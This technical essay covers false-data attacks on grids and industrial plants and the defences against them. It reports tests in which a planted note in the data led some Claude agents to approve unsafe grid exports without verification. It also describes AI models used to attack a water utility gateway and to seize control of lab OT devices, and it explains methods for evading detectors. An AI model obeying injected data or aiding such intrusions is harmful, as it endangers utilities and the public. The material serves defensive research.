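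The estimator did worse because it fits its estimate to all the readings at once. It had four genuine readings and a large number of false solar readings, which had similar stated accuracy and were consistent with one another. At the metered points, the genuine readings typically removed only 16% of the false shift in voltage. In the invented case above, that would raise the estimate from 1.034 to 1.035, and the predicted result of 1.049 would still pass. In the anchored check, a single reading can block the request however many others conflict with it. Even with sixteen meters, the estimator approved 15% of unsafe requests, about as many as the anchored check did with one meter.

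Setting the estimator to give less weight to all solar telemetry closed most of the gap. It then approved 10.4% of unsafe requests, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But the operator has to know in advance which channel to distrust, and the estimator then gives that channel less weight even when its data are accurate. The estimator was the better choice when the attacker controlled only one group of solar systems, because most of the data the estimator combined were true.

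Attacks adapted to each gate were more successful. They got 78% of unsafe requests through the estimator with the added readings and 20% through Xia's gate, even after Xia had fixed a weakness that these tests exposed.

### Wrong phase labels

Most distribution grids carry power on three phases, separate alternating voltages on separate wires. A house or a small solar system usually connects to just one of them, and the utility records which one. *Unbalanced Multi-Phase Distribution Grid Topology Estimation and Bus Phase Identification* (2018) reports that up to 10% of these phase labels are incorrect or unknown in some grids. According to *Micro-Synchrophasors for Power Distribution Monitoring, a Technology Review* (2016), crews often switch phases during repairs and maintenance, and utilities don't always track the change.

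In an invented example, every measurement is correct, but the records place a solar system on phase B, where the voltage is 1.030, when it is actually connected to phase A, where the voltage is 1.044. The system requests to export enough power to raise the voltage by 0.012. The twin adds this to phase B's voltage and gets a safe 1.042, but the export actually raises phase A to 1.056.

Independent meters help less here because the utility looks up each meter's phase in the same records. If those records are wrong, the gate may check the wrong wire or misread what a meter shows. In Xia's tests with one solar system on the wrong phase, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the anchored check approved 28%.

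Xia's second check, the bounded probe, tests the twin's prediction. The gate carries out a half or a quarter of the request and compares the measured voltage change with the predicted one. If the twin predicts a rise of 0.006 at a meter and the meter shows none, something in the model is wrong. A meter that always reads a little high doesn't affect the comparison, because the same error appears in the readings before and after the probe and cancels out. To keep the probe safe, the gate chooses its size on the assumption that the real rise could be up to one and a half times the prediction.

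Under false telemetry, the probe alone let through 94% of unsafe requests because the attack falsified the starting voltage but left the predicted rise roughly correct. With wrong phase labels, the probe alone cut unsafe approvals to 21%, and adding the anchored check cut them to 12%. Most of the remaining failures came from requests where the gate had room for only a quarter-size probe, so the unexpected part of the voltage change was hard to distinguish from meter noise. The two checks together also rejected 30% of safe requests in the wrong-label cases, which is reasonable when the gate's map of the network is wrong.

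Other errors in the records were less dangerous. When a line's electrical resistance was 60% higher than recorded, the ordinary gate approved 24% of unsafe requests and the anchored check with the probe approved 10%. Bad-data detection caught the largest errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, but then also blocked every safe request until someone corrected the records. The same kinds of error could affect the export limits that utilities already send to customers. Geth warns in *Dynamic operating envelopes* that poor data in network models may bias those limits.

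Xia tested only accidental errors of this type, but an attacker with access to the utility's database could produce the same false labels.

### Tests with three Claude models

The language-model agents mostly did not fail in the same way as the ordinary gate, although Xia had expected them to because they would see the same estimate and the same twin. The tests, in November 2026, used three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each model could run the state estimator and the twin, read up to twelve customer meters, carry out one probe, and then approve, reduce, reject or escalate the request.

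With no gate and no instruction to verify the data, the agents read the meters in 89% to 100% of runs. When the telemetry was false, they noticed that meters near the solar systems read higher than the estimate, and reduced or refused the request. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests led to a voltage violation. A simple script, which relied on the estimate and the twin, approved all 174.

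Because the agents were cautious, they released only 68% to 76% of the requested power even when the data were accurate and the request was safe. The trusting script combined with Xia's gate released 96%.

The good result also depended on the agents choosing to check. Xia repeated the tests with a note in the data that appeared to come from the company that manages the solar systems and said verification was not required. Haiku then approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar systems and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. These numbers are small, but the attack was also very simple and was not adapted to how the agents worked.

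Telling the models to follow the gate's rules kept them from fully approving unsafe requests when telemetry was false, though Opus partly approved one and the voltage ended 0.04% above the limit. When phase labels were wrong, the instructions didn't clearly help. Out of 23 unsafe requests, violations went from four to one for Haiku, from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus. The differences for Haiku and Sonnet are small enough to be chance. A script that followed the prompt's rules exactly had six violations, more than any model. Those rules were simpler than the gate's own statistical tests.

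Xia applied the actual gate to the decisions the agents had made without it, and it blocked every violation that followed from the note. Across the three models, it blocked seven of eight violations. The remaining one involved a wrong phase label.

In a second study, Haiku and Sonnet received the gate as a tool. In one version its use was optional, and in the other the grid carried out only approvals that the gate had verified. When the tool was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations in the optional version and 12 in the compulsory one, and Sonnet had 11 and 14, each out of 164 runs with an unsafe request. Nearly all came from wrong phase labels that the gate had failed to detect, so an agent that followed the gate's results perfectly would have made the same mistakes.

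The requirement mattered far more for a script that never called the tool. In the voluntary version, the script caused 72 violations, including one for each of the 52 unsafe requests under false telemetry. In the compulsory version, it caused none, but it also released no power, because the grid rejected every approval that lacked the gate's verification.

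## What attacks outside the laboratory show

Most of the attacks described so far were carried out in a laboratory or a simulation. Fewer attacks by real intruders are on record, and most of them were cruder than those in the research. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) distinguishes two ways to damage a process. An attacker can do it directly, by sending harmful commands, or indirectly, by falsifying the data that a controller or an operator relies on. The attacker also has to keep the staff from stepping in, either by shutting down their screens or by showing them false data. A single attack can therefore use commands to cause the damage and false data to hide it.

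| Case | What the attacker did | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet's pressure attack, Iran, from about 2007 | Sent harmful commands and falsified sensor data | Amount of damage uncertain |
| Stuxnet's rotor-speed attack, Iran, from 2009 | Sent harmful commands while stored speed values went out of date | Amount of damage uncertain |
| fast16, probably Iran, from about 2005 | Falsified simulation results | Effect unknown |
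| Intrusions into PLCs, United States, 2026 | Altered operator displays and controller project files | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | Sent harmful commands | Short blackout |
| Israeli food producer, 2026 | Changed settings and valve positions | Destroyed compressors |
| ZionSiphon, Israel, first seen in 2025 | Tried to change chlorine and pressure settings | Malware deleted itself |
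| Monterrey water utility, Mexico, 2025–26 | Tried to log in to an industrial gateway | No known access to the control system |

### Stuxnet's pressure attack

The Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, and a Dutch mole installed it in the autumn of 2007. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two separate attacks from the malware's code and footage of the plant.

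A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a rotor at very high speed. At Natanz, each cascade had 164 centrifuges connected in 15 stages. The centrifuges were an old design that broke often, so each one had valves that cut it off from the pipes if it started to vibrate. When several centrifuges in one stage were cut off, the gas pressure in the others rose and put more stress on their rotors. Iran therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve and a small pressure controller that opened the valve whenever the pressure exceeded a setpoint.

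The first version of Stuxnet infected the larger controllers above this equipment, each of which supervised up to six cascades. The malware sat between the controller's own program and its electrical signals, and usually passed the signals on unchanged. When the process met a particular combination of conditions, the malware recorded the sensor signals for 21 seconds and then replayed them in a loop. The original program kept running on the recorded values, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens and any alarm software also received the recorded values.

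Meanwhile, the malware closed the valves through which gas leaves the cascade. Gas kept flowing in, so the pressure rose. The exhaust valves should have opened, but Stuxnet had also interfered with their pressure controllers. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that it recalibrated the controllers to read every signal as normal pressure.

If he is right, the attack on those small controllers was purely semantic. A false calibration made the pressure appear normal, so the controllers followed their usual rule and kept the valves shut. The larger controller's program also received false data, but its output no longer had any effect because the malware was operating the valves itself.

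The attack code monitored the state of the centrifuges and stopped before the damage became catastrophic. Pressure high enough to solidify the gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they broke early, which would have looked like the usual breakdowns at Natanz.

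### The rotor-speed attack and the uncertain damage

A second version followed in 2009 and targeted the controllers that set the speed of the rotors. About once a month it ran one of two sequences, alternating between them. The first raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. The second took fifty minutes to slow the rotors almost to a stop and bring them back up, passing them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

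Stuxnet replayed recorded normal readings only during its attack on centrifuge pressure. Many accounts say it did this while the centrifuges spun too fast, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about the malware. The speed attack suspended the controller's normal program for up to an hour. That program updated the speed values in the controller's memory, so any screen that read them would have kept showing the last value from before the attack. A rotor's speed is supposed to stay constant, so an outdated value looked the same as a current one. But Langner points out that experienced staff could have heard the change in noise as 164 centrifuges slowed down together, if they had taken off their ear protection.

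How much damage Stuxnet did is still unclear. Nobody has published how many controllers it infected. Langner notes that the problems international inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause, but Cary and Cebul treat the destruction of centrifuges as established. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the nuclear programme back by two years. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so it could replace broken ones quickly.

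### fast16 and the falsified simulations

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a sabotage program whose components date from the summer of 2005. It infected Windows computers rather than machinery, looked for certain engineering programs as they loaded, and changed their instructions in memory so that they calculated wrong results.

SentinelOne compared fast16's 101 search patterns with software from the period and identified three programs as likely targets, used for work such as crash tests, structural analysis and water modelling. It could not establish what the sabotage was for. Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two targets, the simulation programs LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and concluded that fast16 was built to corrupt simulations of nuclear detonations.

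The fast16 malware acted only under narrow conditions. In LS-DYNA, the user had to have selected one of three models of high explosives, and certain values in the simulation had to have reached five times their starting level. The simulated material also had to reach a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which Symantec says uranium can do only under the shock of an implosion. Above that density, fast16 gradually reduced the calculated pressure, at a rate that would have brought it to 1% of the true value at 60 grams per cubic centimetre.

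If the slope is a straight line, fast16 multiplied the true pressure at density *ρ* by

1 − 0.99 × (*ρ* − 30) / 30

The result would be about 3% too low at a density of 31 and 10% too low at 33. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter Zero Day that a reduction of 1 to 5% would probably not have looked unusual to the engineers.

SentinelOne points out that an engineer who doubted a result could have exposed the sabotage by repeating the calculation on another computer. But fast16 spread across the local network, so the second computer was likely to produce the same wrong result. Xia's safety gate failed for a similar reason when it relied on the same false telemetry as the agent.

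Conclusions about fast16 that go beyond its code are partly inference. Albright names Iran as the target because of the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, but he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The evidence that anyone used fast16 is indirect. Its name appears in a leaked US National Security Agency tool, on a list of software that the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer. Symantec also found that the developers had added support for an older version of the simulation software after a newer one. One explanation is that the users noticed errors in their results, blamed the simulation software and went back to the older version.

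It is unclear whether fast16 was meant to fake failures or successes. Zetter Zero Day reports that the false pressures were meant to make successful tests look like failures. In Symantec's test, the altered program showed the material compressing more than it really would, and Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just odd numbers. Symantec adds that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because fast16 changed single values without changing others that depend on them. Help Net Security therefore goes beyond the evidence when it writes that the engineers had no sign that anything was wrong.

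SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, which holds only if Stuxnet is dated from its discovery in 2010. Zetter Zero Day says the two date from the same period, because Stuxnet's developers registered internet domains for it in November 2005.

### Falsified displays in the United States

The best recent evidence that attackers falsify what operators see comes from the intrusions into American PLCs described earlier. FBI and CISA describe them in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, which they published on 7 April 2026 and updated on 22 July. The agencies believe the group responsible wants to cause disruption inside the United States, and say the activity caused operational disruption and financial loss "in a few cases". They had previously reported similar attacks by CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated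 with Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

The advisory's summary says the intruders interfered with the project files that hold a controller's program and manipulated the data on operators' displays. It doesn't separate the effects of the two, so the losses may have come from the altered files alone. The US environmental regulator, the EPA, is more cautious and describes the intruders as "attempting" both. The case shows that real attackers use false displays, but it is much weaker evidence that one led an operator to take a harmful action.

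### Harmful commands and failed malware

The 2016 attack on Kyiv's power grid relied on commands. The Russian military's malware, CRASHOVERRIDE, found equipment on the grid company's network and operated it, which caused a short blackout. Cary and Cebul report that the attackers also tried and failed to disrupt the grid's protection features. The intruder who destroyed compressors at the Israeli food producer also used commands and settings, and the temperature readings revealed the attack.

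The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026) describes a failed attempt to sabotage Israeli water treatment and desalination plants by changing chlorine and pressure settings. The security company Darktrace analysed the malware, whose first known sample appeared on 29 June 2025, days after the war between Iran and Israel. ZionSiphon is designed to delete itself if it isn't on an Israeli network, but a logic error makes it delete itself on its intended targets too.

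Darktrace says a working version of ZionSiphon could have done real damage. The version it analysed probably could not have, because according to Help Net Security the sabotage function only adds a block of text to a settings file, and most of the code for communicating with industrial equipment is unfinished. The title of DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* leaves open whether ZionSiphon was a first attempt, a psychological operation or both. Either way, it is evidence of intent but not of a successful attack.

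### Is knowledge of the process the scarce ingredient?

Kaspersky's review of the second quarter of 2026 covers about forty attacks on industrial organisations, most of them ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. Its researchers call many modern attempted attacks on automation systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security draws the stronger conclusion from the same review that attackers can reach the controllers, but few know enough about the machinery to break it.

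Good evidence supports the first half of that claim. Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses. The second half fits the most sophisticated cases. Langner argues that Stuxnet's developers must have tested it on a working cascade with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges behave differently. Cary and Cebul report that attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a target's network before acting.

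The ZionSiphon malware does less to show that attackers need detailed knowledge of their target than Help Net Security suggests. DomainTools found that its developers knew the names of Israel's main desalination plants and the vocabulary of reverse osmosis and chlorine dosing. The malware failed because of a programming mistake. CRASHOVERRIDE's developers had incomplete knowledge of their target but still caused a blackout, because part of the malware found devices by guessing their names.

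Attacks may also be rare for reasons unrelated to skill. A Forrester analyst told TechTarget that criminals usually want money and have little interest in hurting people, and that governments probably fear retaliation.

The claim that attackers need detailed knowledge of the process is convincing for precise damage and lasting deception, but weak for crude disruption. Changing a number on a screen or forcing a valve open at random takes little such knowledge, but wearing out centrifuges for months without anyone finding the cause takes a great deal, as does keeping a whole set of false readings consistent.

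### What AI models can already supply

AI may be making some of this knowledge easier to get. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help break into nine Mexican government bodies. At the Monterrey water utility, the intruder was looking for data to steal until Claude identified an industrial gateway on the network as a valuable target. The intruder told Claude to attack it, and Claude tried likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got past the gateway.

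In Booz Allen's laboratory tests, published in October 2026, AI models went much further. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the models received the network's address ranges but no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems, and they met all eight objectives. In the last test, they found a robotic arm, took control of it and, with human approval, moved it.

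In one test, a model found a SCADA gateway that was already logged in to fourteen industrial devices. It recognised that it could send them real commands and "make the operator screens lie", but it only named this as a possibility. Instead, it covered the screens completely, which anyone in a control room would notice at once.

The tests weaken the process-knowledge argument as it applies to networks and devices. One model worked out from network traffic that a relay was critical to safety, and how to impersonate the device it was trying to contact. Moving a robotic arm is still much simpler than causing slow damage that looks like wear. The laboratory's defences also had some effect. In one run, a setting on the equipment kept a model from starting a motor remotely, and one controller did not accept an order to stop straight away.

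### Rare, or hard to recognise?

Waterfall Security Solutions counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. Waterfall sells industrial security products, so it benefits if the threat looks large, although 57 is a small number for the whole world. The figure isn't broken down by method, so readers can't tell how many of the attacks involved false data.

In the six months before the Booz Allen report, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

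There have probably been more semantic attacks than the known ones. Someone uploaded the first version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, in 2007, and no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks it might never have come to light if the attackers hadn't released a second version, which was easier to detect and still contained the old code. A fast16 sample reached the same service in 2017, and its purpose remained unknown until 2026. In both cases, researchers found the sabotage by studying malware, not because a plant reported false data. An attacker who shifts a reading with radio interference, or changes a calibration constant through a valid account, may leave no malware to study, and the plant would probably record the incident as a sensor fault.

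Hidden attacks may still be uncommon, because false data take a lot of work to prepare and many attackers don't need them. Cary and Cebul note that an attacker who blinds the operators has to do the damage quickly, while one who misleads them gains time but must keep the false picture convincing when the operators issue commands. An attacker who wants a blackout or publicity has little use for the extra time. Hidden attacks are therefore most likely to be slow ones, in plants where equipment already fails often enough that a few more failures raise no suspicion.

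There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker deceiving an industrial AI system. Stuxnet fed false data to conventional controllers and their operators, and fast16 falsified the results of engineers' simulations. In 2020, Cary and Cebul discussed attacks on machine-learning detectors only as a future possibility. In the Monterrey intrusion, the attacker used AI as a tool.

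## Defences that test whether readings are true

A plausibility check can't detect false data that are consistent with everything else it receives. A stronger test needs evidence the attacker can't forge, such as a measurement from another channel or a response that only the real process can produce. Signatures prove only which device sent a reading, so they don't provide this evidence.

### Voting among redundant sensors

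The simplest defence is to measure the same thing more than once. Suppose the frozen-food store has three thermometers and the air is at −17 °C. Two read −17.1 and −16.9 °C, and an attacker has shifted the third to −24.0 °C. The average is −19.3 °C, which meets the −18 °C limit, so a single false reading has hidden the problem. The median, or middle value, is −17.1 °C and shows that the store is too warm.

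If the attacker shifts two of the three thermometers' readings, the median becomes −24.0 °C and the vote gives the wrong temperature. With only two thermometers, staff would notice that they disagree but couldn't tell which is wrong.

Most plants have many sensors that measure different things, so they can't simply take a vote. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out what such a plant can still recover. They use a linear model, in which *x* is the state of the plant and *y* is the list of readings from *p* sensors:

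*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ

*y*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ + *e*ₖ

The attacker's errors *e* can have any size but affect only *q* of the sensors, and the operator doesn't know which ones.

An attacker who controls *q* sensors can make two possible states of the plant indistinguishable if their readings would differ at only 2*q* sensors. When the plant is in the first state, the attacker makes *q* of those sensors show what they would show in the second. The operator then has *q* sensors that fit only the first state, *q* that fit only the second, and others that fit both, so no algorithm can determine which state is real. An algorithm can be certain of recovering the true state only if any two possible states produce different readings at more than 2*q* sensors. In a plant with *p* sensors, this is impossible once *q* is half of *p* or more.

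Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost every linear system can correct attacks on as many sensors as is theoretically possible, which is one out of three or four, two out of five, and four out of ten. They use "almost every" in the mathematical sense, so real plants can be exceptions. If the level of one tank affects only one sensor, the other sensors' readings are the same whatever that level is. The plant then can't correct an attack on that sensor, however many others it has.

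Finding the attacked sensors is also hard. The most capable method searches for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the data, but 30 sensors can form more than a billion sets. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of attacked sensors, but it may correct fewer attacks. Their proofs assume an exact model, no noise, and an attacker who keeps control of the same sensors throughout.

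Researchers found a way to increase the number of attacks a plant can correct without buying more sensors. In their example, a local controller has a direct wired connection to the process, which must be out of the attacker's reach, while a supervisory system gets its readings over a wireless link that the attacker can reach. Under certain conditions, engineers can tune the local controller so that any change in the plant shows up at every sensor. The supervisory system can then correct the largest possible number of attacks, and the engineers keep almost complete freedom in how the controller behaves otherwise.

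### Why three sensors can count as one

Suppose all three thermometers in the store work correctly and read −17.1, −16.9 and −17.0 °C, but they send their readings through one gateway. An attacker who controls the gateway subtracts 7 °C from each reading. The agent receives −24.1, −23.9 and −24.0 °C, which agree as closely as the true readings did, and the median is −24.0 °C.

The protection depends on how many separate systems the attacker has to compromise. Fawzi and colleagues note that their result treats an attack on a sensor's communication link as an attack on the sensor, so an attacker who controls this gateway controls all three sensors. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) applies the same principle to the logs of AI agents. Records that share infrastructure can fail together, so a second record is most useful when it comes from a part of the system that the first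 doesn't depend on. Xia's grid gate relied on this independence when it read customer meters through a channel the attacker didn't control.

Suppose three sensors vote on a reading, and each has a separate connection and an independent 5% chance of being under an attacker's control. The chance that the attacker controls at least two of them, enough to decide the vote, is 0.7%. If all three share a gateway that has a 5% chance of being compromised, that chance rises to 5%, the same as for a single sensor. A determined attacker would choose which systems to target, so these odds wouldn't apply, but with separate connections the attacker would still have to break into two systems instead of one.

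Separate cables don't help if one physical cause affects all the sensors, as radio interference did in Tu and colleagues' test chamber. Two thermometers in the same cold draught also give matching readings.

Sensors of different physical kinds are safer because one attack is less likely to work on all of them. In a cold store, the second measurement could be the pressure of the refrigerant as it evaporates, which depends on its temperature. Interference tuned to a thermometer's amplifier would probably not move the needle of a mechanical pressure gauge. But the two measurements never correspond exactly, so the plant has to allow for a larger normal difference between them, and an attacker can hide a small error within it.

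### Reading the signal before it reaches the controller

Out-of-band measurement means attaching a second recorder to the wire between a sensor and the controller and sending its data over a separate network. The recorder captures the electrical signal before any controller, gateway or database can change it.

Many industrial transmitters report their measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If a transmitter covers −40 to +40 °C, a temperature *T* produces

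*I* = 4 + 16 × (*T* + 40) / 80

A sensor in a room at −17 °C outputs 8.6 milliamps, while at −24 °C it would output 7.2. If the recorder measures 8.6 milliamps but the historian shows −24 °C, someone or something changed the value after it left the wire.

Checking the raw sensor signals would catch an altered calibration constant in the controller, a compromised gateway or an edited database. It would probably also have revealed the rising pressure that Stuxnet hid from operators, since the malware replaced the signals inside the controller. Raw signals also exposed accidental faults at a large working factory described by Joe Weiss, which is some evidence that the method works in practice.

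The recorder doesn't help if the signal on the wire is already false. An attacker can chill the probe, point a radio transmitter at it or change a constant in the temperature transmitter. In each case the current is 7.2 milliamps, and both systems record the same wrong temperature.

Hidden circuits inside the sensor have the same effect. *SenTrojan* (2026) modified real sensors so that a remote signal could control their readings. The modified inclination sensors reported angles that were wrong by up to 159°, while an unmodified sensor stayed stable in the same setup. A recorder on a modified sensor's output wire would store the false angle.

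Each signal needs its own recorder input, and the recorder needs a network that an intruder in the plant's systems can't reach. Few companies would do this for thousands of sensors, so it makes most sense for the handful whose false readings could hide a dangerous condition.

### Physical watermarking

A replay attack works because old readings look normal. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a test to detect such attacks. The controller adds a small, secret random variation to each command, and a detector checks whether the readings respond to it, which old readings would not do.

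The one-variable model in *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) shows how this works. The next reading depends on the current one, the command and random disturbances. With the normal command *u* and the secret variation *φ*, that gives

*y*ₖ₊₁ = *ay*ₖ + *b*(*u*ₖ + *φ*ₖ) + *w*ₖ

Here *a* and *b* are known constants and *w* is the disturbance. The detector knows *φ*, so it subtracts everything it can predict:

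*r*ₖ₊₁ = *y*ₖ₊₁ − *ay*ₖ − *b*(*u*ₖ + *φ*ₖ)

If the readings are genuine, only the disturbance *w*ₖ remains. In a replay attack, the readings contain the response to an older variation, *φ*′. The controller calculates its normal commands from the replayed readings, so those commands match the ones from the night of the recording and cancel out. This leaves

*r*ₖ₊₁ = *w*′ₖ + *b*(*φ*′ₖ − *φ*ₖ)

The two variations are independent random numbers, so they don't cancel. If the disturbance has standard deviation *σ* and each variation has standard deviation *s*, the variance of the residual rises from *σ*² to *σ*² + 2*b*²*s*². Without a watermark, the residual would be only *w*′, and a replay under matching conditions would pass.

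The watermark also disturbs the process. The table shows the formulas' results for this model, using a chi-square test with a 1% false-alarm rate. The first column compares the watermark's typical effect on a reading, *bs*, with the disturbance *σ*.

| Watermark's effect relative to the disturbance | Increase in the process's typical fluctuation | Replay detected from 10 readings | Replay detected from 30 readings |
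|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Half as large | 12% | 12% | 28% |
| Equal | 41% | 65% | 97% |
| Twice as large | 124% | 99% | More than 99% |

A cold room may tolerate fluctuations 41% larger than usual, but a machine that cuts metal to within a hundredth of a millimetre may not. A weaker watermark disturbs the process less but needs more readings to reveal an attack, which gives the attacker more time.

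Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) reduce this disturbance in *DynaMark* by changing the watermark's strength during operation. A program trained by trial and error keeps the watermark weak while everything looks normal and strengthens it when the detector picks up signs of a possible attack. They tested it on a software emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a physical stepper motor. They report faster detection and less disturbance than with watermarks of fixed strength. The method needs routine data logs, separate tuning for each process and a safe upper limit on the watermark's strength.

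Watermarking usually requires a good model of the plant. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that starts without the model's constants, estimates them while the plant runs and adjusts the watermark as the estimates improve. The paper proves that, for a linear system, the watermark approaches the best possible one.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to cameras, using a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The attacker replaces the live camera images with recorded ones. No simple equation describes how an image changes, so a neural network compresses each image into a few numbers and predicts how the watermarked command should change them.

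The detector caught the replay in 29 of 30 runs with the watermark and in none of 30 without it. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as about 83%. The median delay was 1.23 seconds. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 30 centimetres in that time, which could be far enough to hit someone. If the evidence of a replay persists, a supervisor program brings the arm to a smooth stop, using measurements of the arm's position and speed that Parameshwaran and colleagues assume the attacker can't falsify.

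None of the tests in these two robot and machine-tool papers took place in a working plant, and the stepper motor was the only physical equipment.

### Which attackers pass a watermark test

The test depends on the attacker not knowing the watermark. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) describes an attacker who can read both the controller's commands and the sensor readings. By studying both, the attacker can learn how the plant responds, separate the watermark from the normal command and add the expected response to the false readings. In the formula, *φ*′ then equals *φ*, so the last term disappears.

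Rubio-Hernán and colleagues proved that the original detector can't catch an attacker who estimates the watermark exactly, and demonstrated this on a simplified simulation of a chemical plant. They proposed using several watermarks instead of one, and this method detected both kinds of attacker in their simulations. Encrypting the commands, an ordinary IT control, would also make the watermark harder to learn.

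An attacker who adds a steady error to the true reading is harder to detect in the frozen-food store. A thermometer that reads 7 °C too low still responds to every variation in compressor power. The error adds only a small constant mismatch to the residual, 7 × (1 − *a*), which is 0.07 °C if *a* is 0.99. Operators could easily mistake that for an error in their model. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) proves that certain watermark tests detect a wider class of attacks than replay alone, but the proof covers only linear systems and a specified form of attack.

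A watermark can't test readings that don't depend on any command. Changing compressor power, for example, doesn't affect the outdoor temperature or tomorrow's electricity price.

### Moving-target defence in power grids

The undetectable grid attack *a* = *Hc* requires the attacker to know *H*, which depends on the electrical properties of the lines. Moving-target defence deliberately changes some of those properties. It uses devices that alter a line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current), which changes how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle. The operator updates *H* to match, while the attacker continues to use the old version.

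For example, in the three-meter system from the section on plausibility checks, meter 3 measured *x*₁ − *x*₂. Suppose the operator changes the line so that meter 3 now measures 1.2 × (*x*₁ − *x*₂). To fake a rise of 1 in *x*₂, the attacker lowers meter 3's reading by 1, but the changed line requires lowering it by 1.2.

| False rise in *x*₂ | Mismatch at meter 3 | Score (alarm above 6.6) | Result |
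|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Passes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.1 | Passes |
| 3 | 0.6 | 9.3 | Alarm |

The attacker can therefore still fake a rise of up to about 2.5. If the operator changes the line by 50% instead of 20%, the limit falls to about 1.2.

Even a large change misses some attacks. If the attacker raises *x*₁ and *x*₂ by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the correct reading of meter 3. The old attack therefore still fits perfectly, whatever its size. The operator has to alter enough lines, in the right places, so that every dangerous error affects at least one of them.

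An attacker can also learn the new properties from new data. Xiao and Weng's neural network learns from past readings. They didn't test it on a system whose properties change, but their results suggest that the operator's advantage lasts only until the attacker has collected enough readings since the latest change. At one set of readings a minute, collecting the 1,440 sets used to train the network would take a day. Xiao and Weng also point out that outside analytics companies now process much of this data, which gives attackers more places to steal it from.

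Changing reactance moves power away from the route the operator would otherwise choose, which can increase losses or generation costs. It also requires the special devices on the lines. If the operator's records are not updated when reactance changes, bad-data detection will raise alarms about genuine readings.

The idea also extends beyond grids. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) applies it to control systems more generally.

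### Recognising a sensor by its noise

Two sensors of the same model never have exactly the same noise, because no two are physically identical. A fingerprinting program records each sensor's noise during normal operation and learns features such as its typical size and how quickly it varies. If the noise later changes, the readings may come from another device or from software.

How well a noise test detects false readings depends heavily on the number of readings. In a hypothetical example, a genuine thermometer has noise with a typical size of 0.050 °C, and an attacker's program imitates it with 0.060 °C. An estimate of the noise from *n* readings has a relative error of about 1/√(2*n*). The 20% difference is three times that error after about 110 readings, which take about two minutes to collect at one reading a second and nearly two hours at one a minute.

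False alarms can make even an accurate fingerprint impractical. If a program tests a sensor every two minutes and wrongly rejects it 1% of the time, it raises about seven false alarms a day for that one sensor. Accuracy measured on a few sensors over a few hours in a laboratory is also weak evidence of accuracy on the same sensors after a year of heat, vibration and wear, all of which can change their noise.

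Fingerprinting can catch invented readings and swapped devices. It is weak against replay, because recorded readings contain the sensor's genuine noise, and against a steady offset, because subtracting 7 from every value doesn't change the noise. It also needs readings with enough digits. If a transmitter rounds to the nearest 0.1 °C and the noise is much smaller, rounding may remove the noise entirely.

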